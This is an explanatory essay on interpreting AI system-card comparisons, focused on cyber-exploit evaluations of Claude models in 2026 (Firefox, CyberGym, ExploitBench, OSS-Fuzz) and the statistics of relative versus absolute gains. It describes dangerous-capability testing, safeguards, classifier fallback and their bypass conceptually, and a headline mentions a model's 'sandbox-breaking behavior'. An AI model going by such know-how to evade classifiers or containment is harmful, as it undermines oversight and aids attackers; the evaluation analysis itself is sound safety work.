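# Does a large gain over an earlier AI model mean the new model is dangerous?

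## Which models is a new model compared with, and why?

Companies test each new large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, before release. Some of the tests check whether the model could help someone break into computers, make a biological weapon, or sway public opinion. The companies usually report that the new model does better than the one it replaces or worse than some stronger one, and seldom give a plain yes or no. The reader has to work out what the comparison implies about risk.

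Claude Opus 4.8, which the US company Anthropic released on 28 May 2026, is a typical case. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares the model's ability to carry out cyber attacks with that of two others. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was "somewhat more capable" than Claude Opus 4.7, the model it replaced, on most of the cyber tests, though the two performed about equally with safeguards on. It also remained "substantially behind" Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and kept from general release.

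The comparisons show that Opus 4.8 is more capable than Opus 4.7 and less capable than Mythos Preview, but not whether it is dangerous. A reader who sees only the first comparison may conclude that Anthropic is selling a better hacking tool, while one who sees only the second may think the model is fairly tame because the company already has something much stronger. Suppose general release does serious harm above some level of cyber ability. The ranking of the three models doesn't show where that level is. If it is above Opus 4.8's ability, the gain over Opus 4.7 is harmless. If it is below Opus 4.7's, both models are dangerous and the gain makes a bad situation a little worse. If it is between the two, being "somewhat more capable" than Opus 4.7 is enough to make Opus 4.8 dangerous.

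Settling which case holds requires evidence from outside the comparison. Anthropic sold Opus 4.7 openly but held Mythos Preview back, largely because of Mythos Preview's cyber skills, which suggests that the company placed the dangerous level somewhere between the two. But this is evidence about the company's judgement, which was not a formal one. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the restriction did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk.

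### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to report the tests it ran and their results. The Opus 4.8 card is more than 240 pages long and covers subjects ranging from cyber attacks to spreadsheet work. Much of it reports capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Some of these are automated, and others need people. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

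Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from all of its models at the time of publication, given their abilities, the ways someone could misuse them and the protections in place. Anthropic does not write a new Risk Report for every model. Instead, each new model's system card describes how that model changes the latest Risk Report's assessment, if at all. This explains much of the comparative language in system cards, such as "does not advance the capability frontier", which means that the company already has a more capable model.

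According to the Opus 4.8 card, the Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of a new model's risks if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public. Because the comparison includes only analysed models, several small gains can add up to a significant one. They will not add up if Anthropic voluntarily analyses each new model, because each analysis adds a more capable model to the comparison.

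### The terms

A *reference model* is any model that a new one is compared with. Opus 4.8 had two. One was its *predecessor*, Opus 4.7, which it replaced in the same product line, and the other was a *stronger reference model*, Mythos Preview. The choice of reference model can determine whether a new model appears to have improved or got worse. In one biology test, in which models designed RNA sequences from a small set of measurements, Opus 4.8 did modestly better than Opus 4.7 but worse than Opus 4.6, the model before that.

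A *relative gain* states the new model's result as a multiple or percentage of a reference model's result. *Absolute capability* is what the model can do regardless of what other models can do, measured against the task, human performance or a level of harm. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of 1,829 known software flaws, a 10.2% relative increase over the 81.3% that Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered. Subtracting one percentage from the other gives a difference of 8.3 *percentage points*.

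Relative and absolute measures can lead to different conclusions about a model. On a test of virology questions that include images, Anthropic reports a score of 0.47 for Opus 4.8, compared with 0.50 for Opus 4.7. Human experts averaged 0.221. A report of the change alone would have shown a small decline and left out that the new model scored more than twice as high as the experts.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says stronger protections are needed. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons when a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The definition's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline stays the same as new models come out, and the definition doesn't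 refer to a model's predecessor.

*Safeguards* are the access limits, monitoring, and classifiers that a developer places around a model to restrict what users can get from it. Classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Safeguards complicate every comparison because a result may reflect the model alone or the model plus its safeguards. Developers can get closer to the underlying ability by testing a *helpful-only model*, a version with reduced harmlessness training, to see what the model could do if it did not refuse. Anthropic used one for some analyses in the Mythos Preview card.

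Results also depend on *elicitation*, the prompts, tools, time and attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. In the RNA test, each model had two hours of tool use, up to one million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and eight attempts. In a second version, Anthropic gave the models 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, and both Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview benefited. A comparison is fair only if both models had similar elicitation, and even then it is little guide to what either could do with more time, tokens or help.

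### Anthropic's models in 2026

The models used for comparison change quickly. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, six weeks before announcing it publicly, and the model's card describes a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after that announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* reported that the company's chart showed Opus 4.7 ahead of Opus 4.6 and rival models from OpenAI and Google on a number of benchmarks, but behind Mythos Preview.

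Opus 4.8 then filled nearly every role in under six months. It was the new model on 28 May. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair puts Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. By 30 June Opus 4.8 was the stronger reference model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) sets its scores beside those of the cheaper Sonnet 5 and labels it "a more generally capable model, for reference". On 24 July it became a predecessor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) says that Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's result on a software engineering test but remained behind Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. In November Opus 4.8 was a fallback, supplying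 the answer when the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 block a cyber request, according to Help Net Security.

Later launches used more recent models for comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares their cyber skills with those of Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) compares Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 and with Fable 5.1, which Opus 5.5 matches on most work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the newest pair on 9 November, and the two are again one model with two sets of safeguards.

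| Launch in 2026 | Model | Who could use it at launch |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | General release |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners, for defensive cyber work |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | General release |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | General release |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | General release, with added safeguards |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted partners |
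| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | General release |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | General release |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | General release, with added safeguards |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted people and organisations |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | General release |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | General release, with added safeguards |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that pass a verification programme |

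Fable 5, whose underlying model was stronger than Mythos Preview, became generally available nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced and twelve days after Opus 4.8. If people were reassured in late May because the powerful model was not publicly available, that reason soon disappeared.

However, the model that went on sale in June did not offer all of that power. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 would answer requests on some topics, including cybersecurity, and that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. So most customers had the stronger model for most purposes, while a would-be attacker who failed to get past the classifiers had Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since relaxed these limits. It states in the September card that Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, though its classifiers still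 block other risky cyber work. The uses permitted under "general release, with added safeguards" therefore depend on the date.

HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of pre-training (usually the first stage of building a model) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay precautionary and said that no safety incident had prompted it.

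### Why developers compare at all

Developers compare a new model with older ones partly because test scores, unlike temperatures or weights, have no natural units. A score of 0.47 on a set of virology questions depends on how hard the questions are, and only the people who wrote them have a good sense of that. An older model's score on the same questions gives readers something to compare it with. Human results are a better comparison, but they are scarce. Anthropic could compare models with 57 people on the RNA test because a partner company had been giving it to people since 2018, but it had no human results for a related test on predicting which virus shells assemble properly. Scores on a new test are even harder to interpret. Some of the cyber tests in the Opus 4.8 card had never been used in a system card before, so readers had no earlier published results for comparison.

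A developer can also use the comparison to decide how much testing to do, which can save money and time. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic paid for expert red teaming and for uplift trials in biology. For Opus 4.8, it ran only automated tests of chemical and biological risk and skipped everything that needed human participants, reasoning that the model did not go beyond Mythos Preview. If a developer has a new model every few weeks and repeats the full set of tests each time, it will hardly finish one assessment before the next is due.

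Developers also compare a new model with its predecessor because their audience wants that comparison. Customers want to know what they gain by switching, and they make comparisons of their own. Axios notes that Opus 4.7 arrived amid weeks of complaints that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, including one from a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. Regulators have read the previous card and mainly need to know which of its conclusions still stand. Both groups have good reason to ask what has changed, but readers can easily mistake the answer for a judgment about whether the new model is dangerous.

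### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI gives thresholds a more prominent place. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has separate sections for the tests that bear on each level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme of "High" and "Critical" capabilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the card's verdict that both new models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That claim is absolute, but the card also compares the models with earlier ones. It describes them as the most capable models OpenAI has released for cyber tasks, and reports that they behaved much like GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, on most tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends).

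The cyber results also mix the two kinds of claim. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of an attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts on a set of recent browser flaws, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model broke into a fully protected target. The two percentages show a large improvement over the earlier model but don't reveal either of Irregular's findings.

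In OpenAI's launch material, the reference model is often a competitor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a claim that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model took part. Fable's safeguards work through fallback, so they may have affected the comparison even though the test wasn't about safety.

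Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between 10 and 18 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that these names replace the old Pro and Flash labels, so anyone who reads that Carbon is a large improvement first has to work out which earlier model it improves on.

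## How can one result be both a large jump and a small one?

One cyber test in the Opus 4.8 card uses Firefox 147, a version of the web browser with flaws that were fixed by the next release. Anthropic gave each model crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. The model had to turn a crash into an exploit that read a secret and copied it to another directory, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. Each model had five trials starting from each of 50 crash categories, or 250 in all. A full working exploit scored 1.0. Register control, meaning control over values the processor is working with, is a step toward an exploit and scored 0.5. The test left out the browser's process sandbox, a barrier that a real attacker would also have to get through.

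With safeguards off, Opus 4.7 produced a full Firefox exploit in 1.2% of trials (3 trials), Opus 4.8 in 8.8% (22) and Mythos Preview in 70.8% (177). Someone could accurately report either that Opus 4.8 succeeded about seven times as often as its predecessor, or that it failed in more than 90% of trials and came nowhere near Mythos Preview.

### Four measures of the same gain

The enthusiast uses the *ratio*, 22 divided by 3, or about 7.3. The *difference* between the two success rates is 7.6 percentage points, or 19 more exploits in 250 trials. The ratio doesn't show the starting rate. A rise from 0.012% to 0.088% would have the same ratio, but neither model would be likely to produce any exploits in 250 trials.

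The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. Opus 4.8 produced seven times as many full exploits as Opus 4.7, but it failed to produce one in 228 trials, about 8% fewer than Opus 4.7's 247.

The *odds ratio* avoids this problem. The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures, which gives 3/247 for Opus 4.7 and 22/228 for Opus 4.8. Dividing the second by the first gives about 7.9. Counting failures instead gives 1/7.9, the same factor inverted. When successes are rare, the odds ratio is close to the plain ratio, but the two differ more as success becomes common. Mythos Preview produced 8 times as many exploits as Opus 4.8, but its odds of success were 25 times as high.

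The *share of the gap closed* compares a model's gain with the earlier model's distance from a stronger one. Opus 4.7 trailed Mythos Preview by 69.6 points, and Opus 4.8 gained 7.6 of them, or about 11%. This measure is useful for placing a model between two others, but it depends on which stronger model is used. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Opus 5 that Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 221 of 250 trials. Measured against Mythos 5, the same 7.6-point gain closed only about 9% of the gap.

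These measures can even rank two launches in opposite orders. Opus 5 produced 131 full exploits on the same test, about 6 times as many as Opus 4.8. By ratio, that was a slightly smaller advance than Opus 4.8 had made over its own predecessor. But Opus 5 added 109 exploits while Opus 4.8 had added only 19, so its gain of 43.6 points was nearly six times as large. How much those extra exploits would matter to an attacker is a separate question, which depends on things like the number of attempts he can afford.

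### Counting partial successes

If success in the same trials means getting at least as far as register control, Opus 4.7 succeeded in 35.2% of them, Opus 4.8 in 68.8% and Mythos Preview in 86.8%. The ratio of Opus 4.8's success rate to Opus 4.7's falls from 7.3 to about 2, while the difference grows from 7.6 percentage points to 33.6. Opus 4.8 closes about 65% of the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, up from about 11%.

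The measures differ because Opus 4.8 improved most at the earlier stage. Among trials that reached at least register control, Opus 4.7 went on to a full exploit in 3%, Opus 4.8 in 13% and Mythos Preview in 82%. So Opus 4.8 often got partway but seldom finished. Full exploits are the main evidence of what the model can do unaided. Partial successes matter more if the concern is a skilled person finishing the exploit, or the next model in the line.

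One could also average the scores, counting register control as half an exploit. The averages are 0.18 for Opus 4.7, 0.39 for Opus 4.8 and 0.79 for Mythos Preview, which puts Opus 4.8 about a third of the way between the other two. But this comparison depends on the value given to register control, and nothing in the test establishes that it is worth half an exploit.

### How much could be chance?

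The ratio of 7.3 has only three successes in its denominator. If Opus 4.7 had succeeded one more time, the ratio would have been 5.5, and with one fewer success it would have been 11.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain the ratio is. It is usually calculated from the ratio's logarithm, whose standard error here is √(1/3 − 1/250 + 1/22 − 1/250), or about 0.61. Nearly all of that comes from the 1/3, the term for Opus 4.7's three successes. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 2 to about 24. The data are good evidence that Opus 4.8 is better at this task, but only weak evidence of how many times better. The difference between the two success rates is less uncertain, with an interval from about 4 to 11 percentage points.

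This calculation treats the 250 trials as independent, but they may not be. If the five trials that start from one crash category tend to succeed or fail together, they provide less information than five unrelated trials. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. For example, if the correlation were 0.25 in groups of five, the variance would double and the interval for the ratio would widen to roughly 1.4 to 40.

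The trials also don't work well as a broad sample of Firefox flaws. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's results for the card it published in April and found that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash category the model had started from. It then repeated the test without crashes from those bugs. According to *Firefox 147*, an online transcription of the card's charts, the share of trials in which Mythos Preview produced a full exploit fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. On that version, no weaker model could trail Mythos Preview by more than 4.4 points, less than the gap between the two Opus models on the original version. More trials of the original test would give a more precise estimate of how well a model exploits those two bugs, but wouldn't show much about its ability to exploit others.

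Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better once the two bugs were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet 4.6 could recognise that these bugs were promising but could not exploit them, and that it explored the other bugs more thoroughly when those two were missing. If so, it scored low on the original test partly because it spent effort on bugs it couldn't exploit.

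Scores also vary between runs of the same model. Sonnet 4.6's rate of at least partial success doubled from 4.4% of trials in the transcription to 8.8% in the Opus 4.8 card, which uses a more recent run. Opus 4.8's rate of partial success was also about double Opus 4.7's, but that gain was 33.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for Sonnet 4.6.

The predecessor's score may have been low for another reason. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it disclosed that it had experimented during training with selectively reducing the model's cyber capabilities. If the company did less of this with Opus 4.8, some of the ratio could reflect an ability that training had previously suppressed. The evidence for this is thin, since Opus 4.7 still did better in the Firefox test than Opus 4.6, which produced 2 full exploits in 250 trials. But nobody outside Anthropic knows what Opus 4.7 would have scored without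 the experiment.

### The same three models on other tests

Three other tests in the Opus 4.8 card compare the same models. CyberGym gives a model a general description of a known flaw in open-source software and asks it to reproduce the flaw. The score is the share of the 1,507 tasks that the model solves at the first attempt. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 "capability flags" for progress towards a complete exploit. Anthropic ran a plain version and one called AutoNudge, which prompts the model to continue if it stops early and to finish when its budget is running low.

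OSS-Fuzz gives the model the least guidance. The model gets an entry point into a fully patched program and has to find a flaw by itself, then start turning it into an exploit. The test uses about 830 entry points from 228 open-source projects. A crash scores 0.2, and a control-flow hijack, in which the attacker redirects what the program does next, scores 1.0.

| Test and measure, safeguards off | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 ÷ Opus 4.7 | Difference | Share of gap closed |
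|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, full exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% | 7.3 | 7.6 points | 11% |
| Firefox 147, register control or better | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% | 2.0 | 33.6 points | 65% |
| CyberGym, flaw reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% | 1.08 | 5.7 points | 57% |
| ExploitBench with AutoNudge, mean flags of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 | 1.5 | 1.79 flags | 29% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a control-flow hijack | 0 | 0 | 12 | undefined | 0 | 0% |

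Opus 4.8 is more than seven times as good as its predecessor, 8% better, or no better, depending on the row. In the plain version of ExploitBench, the scores were 3.46, 5.02 and 9.55, so the nudging made little difference to the comparison there.

A ratio is a poor guide even to the number of extra successes. On CyberGym, an 8% gain meant that Opus 4.8 reproduced about 86 more flaws than Opus 4.7. The sevenfold gain in the Firefox test amounted to 19 exploits, most of which may have relied on the same two bugs.

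Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 as roughly equivalent on OSS-Fuzz. Opus 4.7's best results were higher, with scores of 0.8 on three targets, while Opus 4.8 reached 0.6 once and never exceeded it. Mythos Preview was far ahead of both, scoring above zero on 76.7% of targets, about twice Opus 4.8's 38.5%. So the Firefox ratio does not carry over to a test in which the model must find the flaw itself.

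### Floors and ceilings

The rows differ partly because some tests are harder than others. A *floor effect* occurs when a test is so hard that most models score close to zero. Small differences in score then produce very large ratios or undefined ones. On OSS-Fuzz, the two Opus models achieved no hijacks and Mythos Preview achieved twelve, so a ratio to either Opus model's count is undefined.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 0.36% for 830 attempts. Mythos Preview hijacked about 1.4% of the targets, so its rate is probably at least four times that of the Opus models, and the results set no upper limit on the ratio.

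A *ceiling effect* is the reverse. It occurs when a test is so easy that good models have little or no room to improve their scores. Opus 4.7 already solved 73.1% of CyberGym, so a perfect successor would have scored only 1.37 times as much, compared with 83 times as much in the Firefox test. On Cybench, an older set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic used, in every one of ten trials, so a stronger model could only have tied with it.

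Odds ratios partly correct for differences in difficulty between tests. If an improvement multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor on easy and hard tasks, the factor of 7.9 that takes a model from 1.2% to 8.8% on a very hard task would take it from 50% to 89% on a moderately hard one. Composite capability indices, which combine many tests into one score, rest on a similar idea. But the odds ratio between the two Opus models is only 1.4 on CyberGym, and it is 4.1 for register control in Firefox, where successes are common. Floors and ceilings therefore can't explain all of the disagreement between the tests. Opus 4.8 seems to have improved more at working towards an exploit from a known crash than at reproducing a flaw from a description.

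When models approach the maximum score on a test, developers replace it with a harder one. Anthropic dropped Cybench from the Opus 4.8 card and CyberGym from the Opus 5 card because the best models had nearly reached the top score on both. This is sensible, but earlier models score closer to zero on harder tests, so the ratios at later launches will tend to be larger even if models improve at the same pace. A reader who sees a 10% gain one year and a fivefold gain the next should first check whether the test has changed.

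### Pass-or-fail scoring

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench partly because they objected to scoring exploits as pass or fail. Their paper, *ExploitBench* (2026), describes exploitation as a ladder. An attacker first reaches the flawed code, then triggers the flaw, builds tools for reading and writing memory inside the engine, breaks out of the engine's own sandbox, and finally runs code of their choice. Many earlier tests gave full credit for causing a crash, which is near the bottom of the ladder.

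Lee and Brumley ran Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview with the same software and 300-turn limit. A turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. They gave each model three attempts at each flaw and credited it with everything it achieved in any attempt.

| Highest demand of the test | Flaws, Opus 4.7 | Flaws, Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 1.0 |
| Trigger the flaw | 24 | 37 | 1.5 |
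| Read or write memory inside the engine | 12 | 35 | 2.9 |
| Read or write memory outside it | 0 | 21 | no finite value |
| Run code of the attacker's choice | 0 | 18 | no finite value |

The two models look equal on the first row and incomparable on the last, so the size of the gap depends on which row a tester counts as success. This helps explain the narrow range of scores on CyberGym, where a model mainly has to reproduce a flaw by causing a crash. Models that both score zero on one row can also differ on others. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, got the same zero as Opus 4.7 for running code, but it triggered only 5 of the flaws and built no memory tools.

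Steady progress can look sudden when only the highest level of success counts as a pass. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model has the same chance of completing each one, and a single failure ruins the attempt, then the chance of a full exploit is the chance of completing one step, raised to the tenth power. To get the Firefox results, Opus 4.7 would need to complete each step 64% of the time, Opus 4.8 78% and Mythos Preview 97%. Opus 4.8's sevenfold gain in exploits over Opus 4.7 would then come from a gain of about a fifth in per-step reliability, which would put it about 44% of the way from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview. Real exploits don't have ten equal and independent steps, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates.

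Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument famous in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported that some abilities were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in large ones. Schaeffer and his colleagues traced many of these jumps to the scoring. When they marked arithmetic answers as right or wrong, performance stayed near zero and then rose sharply as models grew. When they instead counted the wrong symbols in each answer, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the sudden abilities they found on one large collection of tests appeared under two kinds of scoring, both all-or-nothing.

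Jason Wei, who had led the best-known paper on sudden abilities, replied in a 2023 essay, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that people want the exact answer for many tasks. For example, a sum is wrong even if only one digit is wrong. Another objection comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which compared models by how well they predicted text during training. Performance on some tasks stayed at chance level until this prediction error fell below a certain point, and the pattern persisted with smoother scores. So the choice of scoring can create a jump, but not every jump necessarily comes from the scoring.

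Wei's point has some force for exploits, since an attacker gains little from completing nine steps if the tenth fails. But the smoother score gives earlier warning. In the later ExploitBench runs that Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 card, Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete code-execution exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. The average number of flags in the AutoNudge version rose from 5.56 to 10.14. Anyone tracking only complete exploits would have seen almost nothing from Opus 4.8 and then a fiftyfold increase two months later, but Opus 4.8 was already well ahead of Opus 4.7 in flags.

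### Comparing like with like

All of these calculations assume that the models were tested under the same conditions: the same tasks, budget, grader, safeguard setting and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and runs the test), with similar elicitation. A difference in any of these can produce an apparent gain or hide a real one.

Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview listed a CyberGym score of 67% for Opus 4.6. Nine days later, the launch chart for Opus 4.7 listed 73.8% for Opus 4.6 and 73.1% for Opus 4.7. The new model therefore scored about six points higher than its predecessor if the older score comes from the card, and slightly lower if it comes from the chart. The chart offers the fairer comparison because Anthropic presented both scores side by side.

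The budget matters most at the top of the ladder. In the runs by Lee and Brumley, Mythos Preview typically completed its exploits between turns 110 and 200. With a limit of 100 turns, it would have completed few or none, and most of its lead over Opus 4.7 in the bottom row of the table would have disappeared. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than time because a time limit penalises models on slow servers. They cite a competing test in which some models fitted about eight times as many turns into two hours as others. But even with the same turn limit, an average attempt cost $204 for Mythos Preview and $30 for Opus 4.7.

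Elicitation can reverse a ranking. Without coaching, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro built memory tools inside the engine for 16 of the 41 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for 13. With AutoNudge-style prompts, GPT-5.5 rose to 22 and Gemini fell to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 16 flaws with coaching and 18 without. Giving every model the same prompts therefore does not guarantee that each shows its full ability. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) uses ExploitBench to compare runs that end when the model stops on its own with runs that restart from a summary of its progress.

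ExploitBench checks each flag with a fixed program, so every model is graded the same way. ExploitGym, a larger exploit test in the Opus 5 card, also requires a judgement about whether the model exploited the intended flaw or a different one. Anthropic notes that each model judged its own attempts. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on ExploitGym may therefore partly reflect a difference in grading as well as in ability.

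A test's tasks can change while its name stays the same. CoBench is Anthropic's internal test of diagnosing engineering faults. Anthropic's September card warns that its CoBench scores can't be compared directly with those published in August, because they come from a slightly larger set of problems. Sometimes a change turns out to matter little, though a reader couldn't know that in advance. Between the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards, Anthropic raised the number of ExploitBench trials from three to five and used a longer time limit than the test's makers had set, and Opus 4.8's average with AutoNudge moved only from 5.45 to 5.56.

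Safeguards have the largest effect. With them off, Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the CyberGym flaws, compared with 73.1% for Opus 4.7. With them on, Opus 4.8 reproduced 1.0% and Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.1%. In the Firefox test, neither model scored anything with safeguards on. Opus 4.8 is therefore better at CyberGym only with safeguards off, and ordinary customers could use it only with them on.

### How readers respond to relative figures

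A drug that halves a risk may save many lives or almost none, so a ratio alone can mislead badly. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. In October 1995, for example, the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that a newer generation of contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots compared with older pills. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier, Kurz-Milcke and colleagues, 2007) reports that about 1 in 7,000 women taking the older pills had a clot, compared with about 2 in 7,000 taking the newer ones.

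Many women stopped taking the pill in alarm. The paper cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the following year, and points out that pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than the newer pills do. The doubling was real, but the public needed to know that it meant one extra case in 7,000 women, which most of the news coverage omitted.

Akl, Oxman, Herrin and colleagues (2011) reviewed 35 controlled studies in which health professionals or members of the public saw the same information in different forms. They did the review, *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Compared with people who saw the absolute reduction in risk, people who saw the relative reduction thought the effect was larger, by 0.41 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers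 vary), and found it more persuasive, by 0.66 standard deviations. Their understanding was about the same, with a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations.

The review is a limited guide to AI because it concerned medical decisions, mostly about treatments that reduce a risk, and none of the studies tested policymakers, who are among the main readers of system cards. Still, there is no obvious reason why a "sevenfold" increase in exploits should affect readers less than a "50%" reduction in heart attacks. The review also found that people understood frequencies, such as 3 in 250, better than percentages or probabilities. Expressed as frequencies, the Firefox result is that full exploits rose from 3 in 250 trials to 22, compared with 177 for Mythos Preview. Readers who want the ratio can still work it out from these numbers.

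## What makes a capability dangerous in absolute terms?

A rate of 22 exploits in 250 trials is still only a test result, and exploits run on Anthropic's own computers harm nobody. To do harm with an exploit, someone would have to get hold of the model, pick a target, carry out the rest of the attack and get past the target's defences. A test score usually measures only one step in this process.

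### From a test score to harm

The chain starts with *ability on the task*, which the score measures. *Ability under real conditions* may be lower. For example, the Firefox test supplied the crashes and left out the browser's process sandbox, so a real attacker would have more to do. Ability under real conditions may also be higher, because an attacker who cares about one target can spend weeks on it, and many organisations run old software with well-known flaws.

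*Access* can matter more than either. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out multistage cyber operations. Anthropic ran the same model through 50 trials, five on each of ten challenges, at each of three levels of access. At the level open to everyone, the safeguards blocked every trial at the first prompt. The model succeeded in 4 trials at the level for approved defenders and in 34 at the level for approved teams that stage mock attacks.

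Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work because the same skills serve attackers and defenders. The danger from Opus 5.5 therefore depends partly on how well Anthropic checks applicants to the program and how hard its classifiers are to bypass. It also depends on how well the model is secured against theft, since someone who stole it could run it without the classifiers.

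*Other steps* may still block the harm. An extortionist needs a way to collect the money, and someone making a biological weapon needs materials and practical laboratory skill. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 4.8 card that hands-on laboratory knowledge, operational constraints and the difficulty of acquiring materials are still hard to quantify, which makes it hard to estimate real-world risk from a measured gain in ability.

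Defenders have the models too. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for organisations that secure critical software. According to Help Net Security, its partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. An attacker can still use a flaw after it has been found, until its owner fixes it.

The last link is *severity*. A successful attack might deface a website or cut off a region's electricity, and the same exploit could be part of either attack.

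### What a tenfold gain changes

Suppose a criminal gang can produce 20 working exploits a year but has only enough people to carry out 4 break-ins, each of which uses one exploit. A new model raises the supply of exploits tenfold, to 200. The gang still carries out 4 break-ins a year because it doesn't have enough people for more.

A second gang has enough people for 40 break-ins a year but can produce only 2 exploits a year. The same tenfold gain gives it 20 exploits, which raises its break-ins from 2 to 20. If the next model brings another tenfold gain, the gang will have 200 exploits but only enough people for 40 break-ins, so the second gain will only double the harm.

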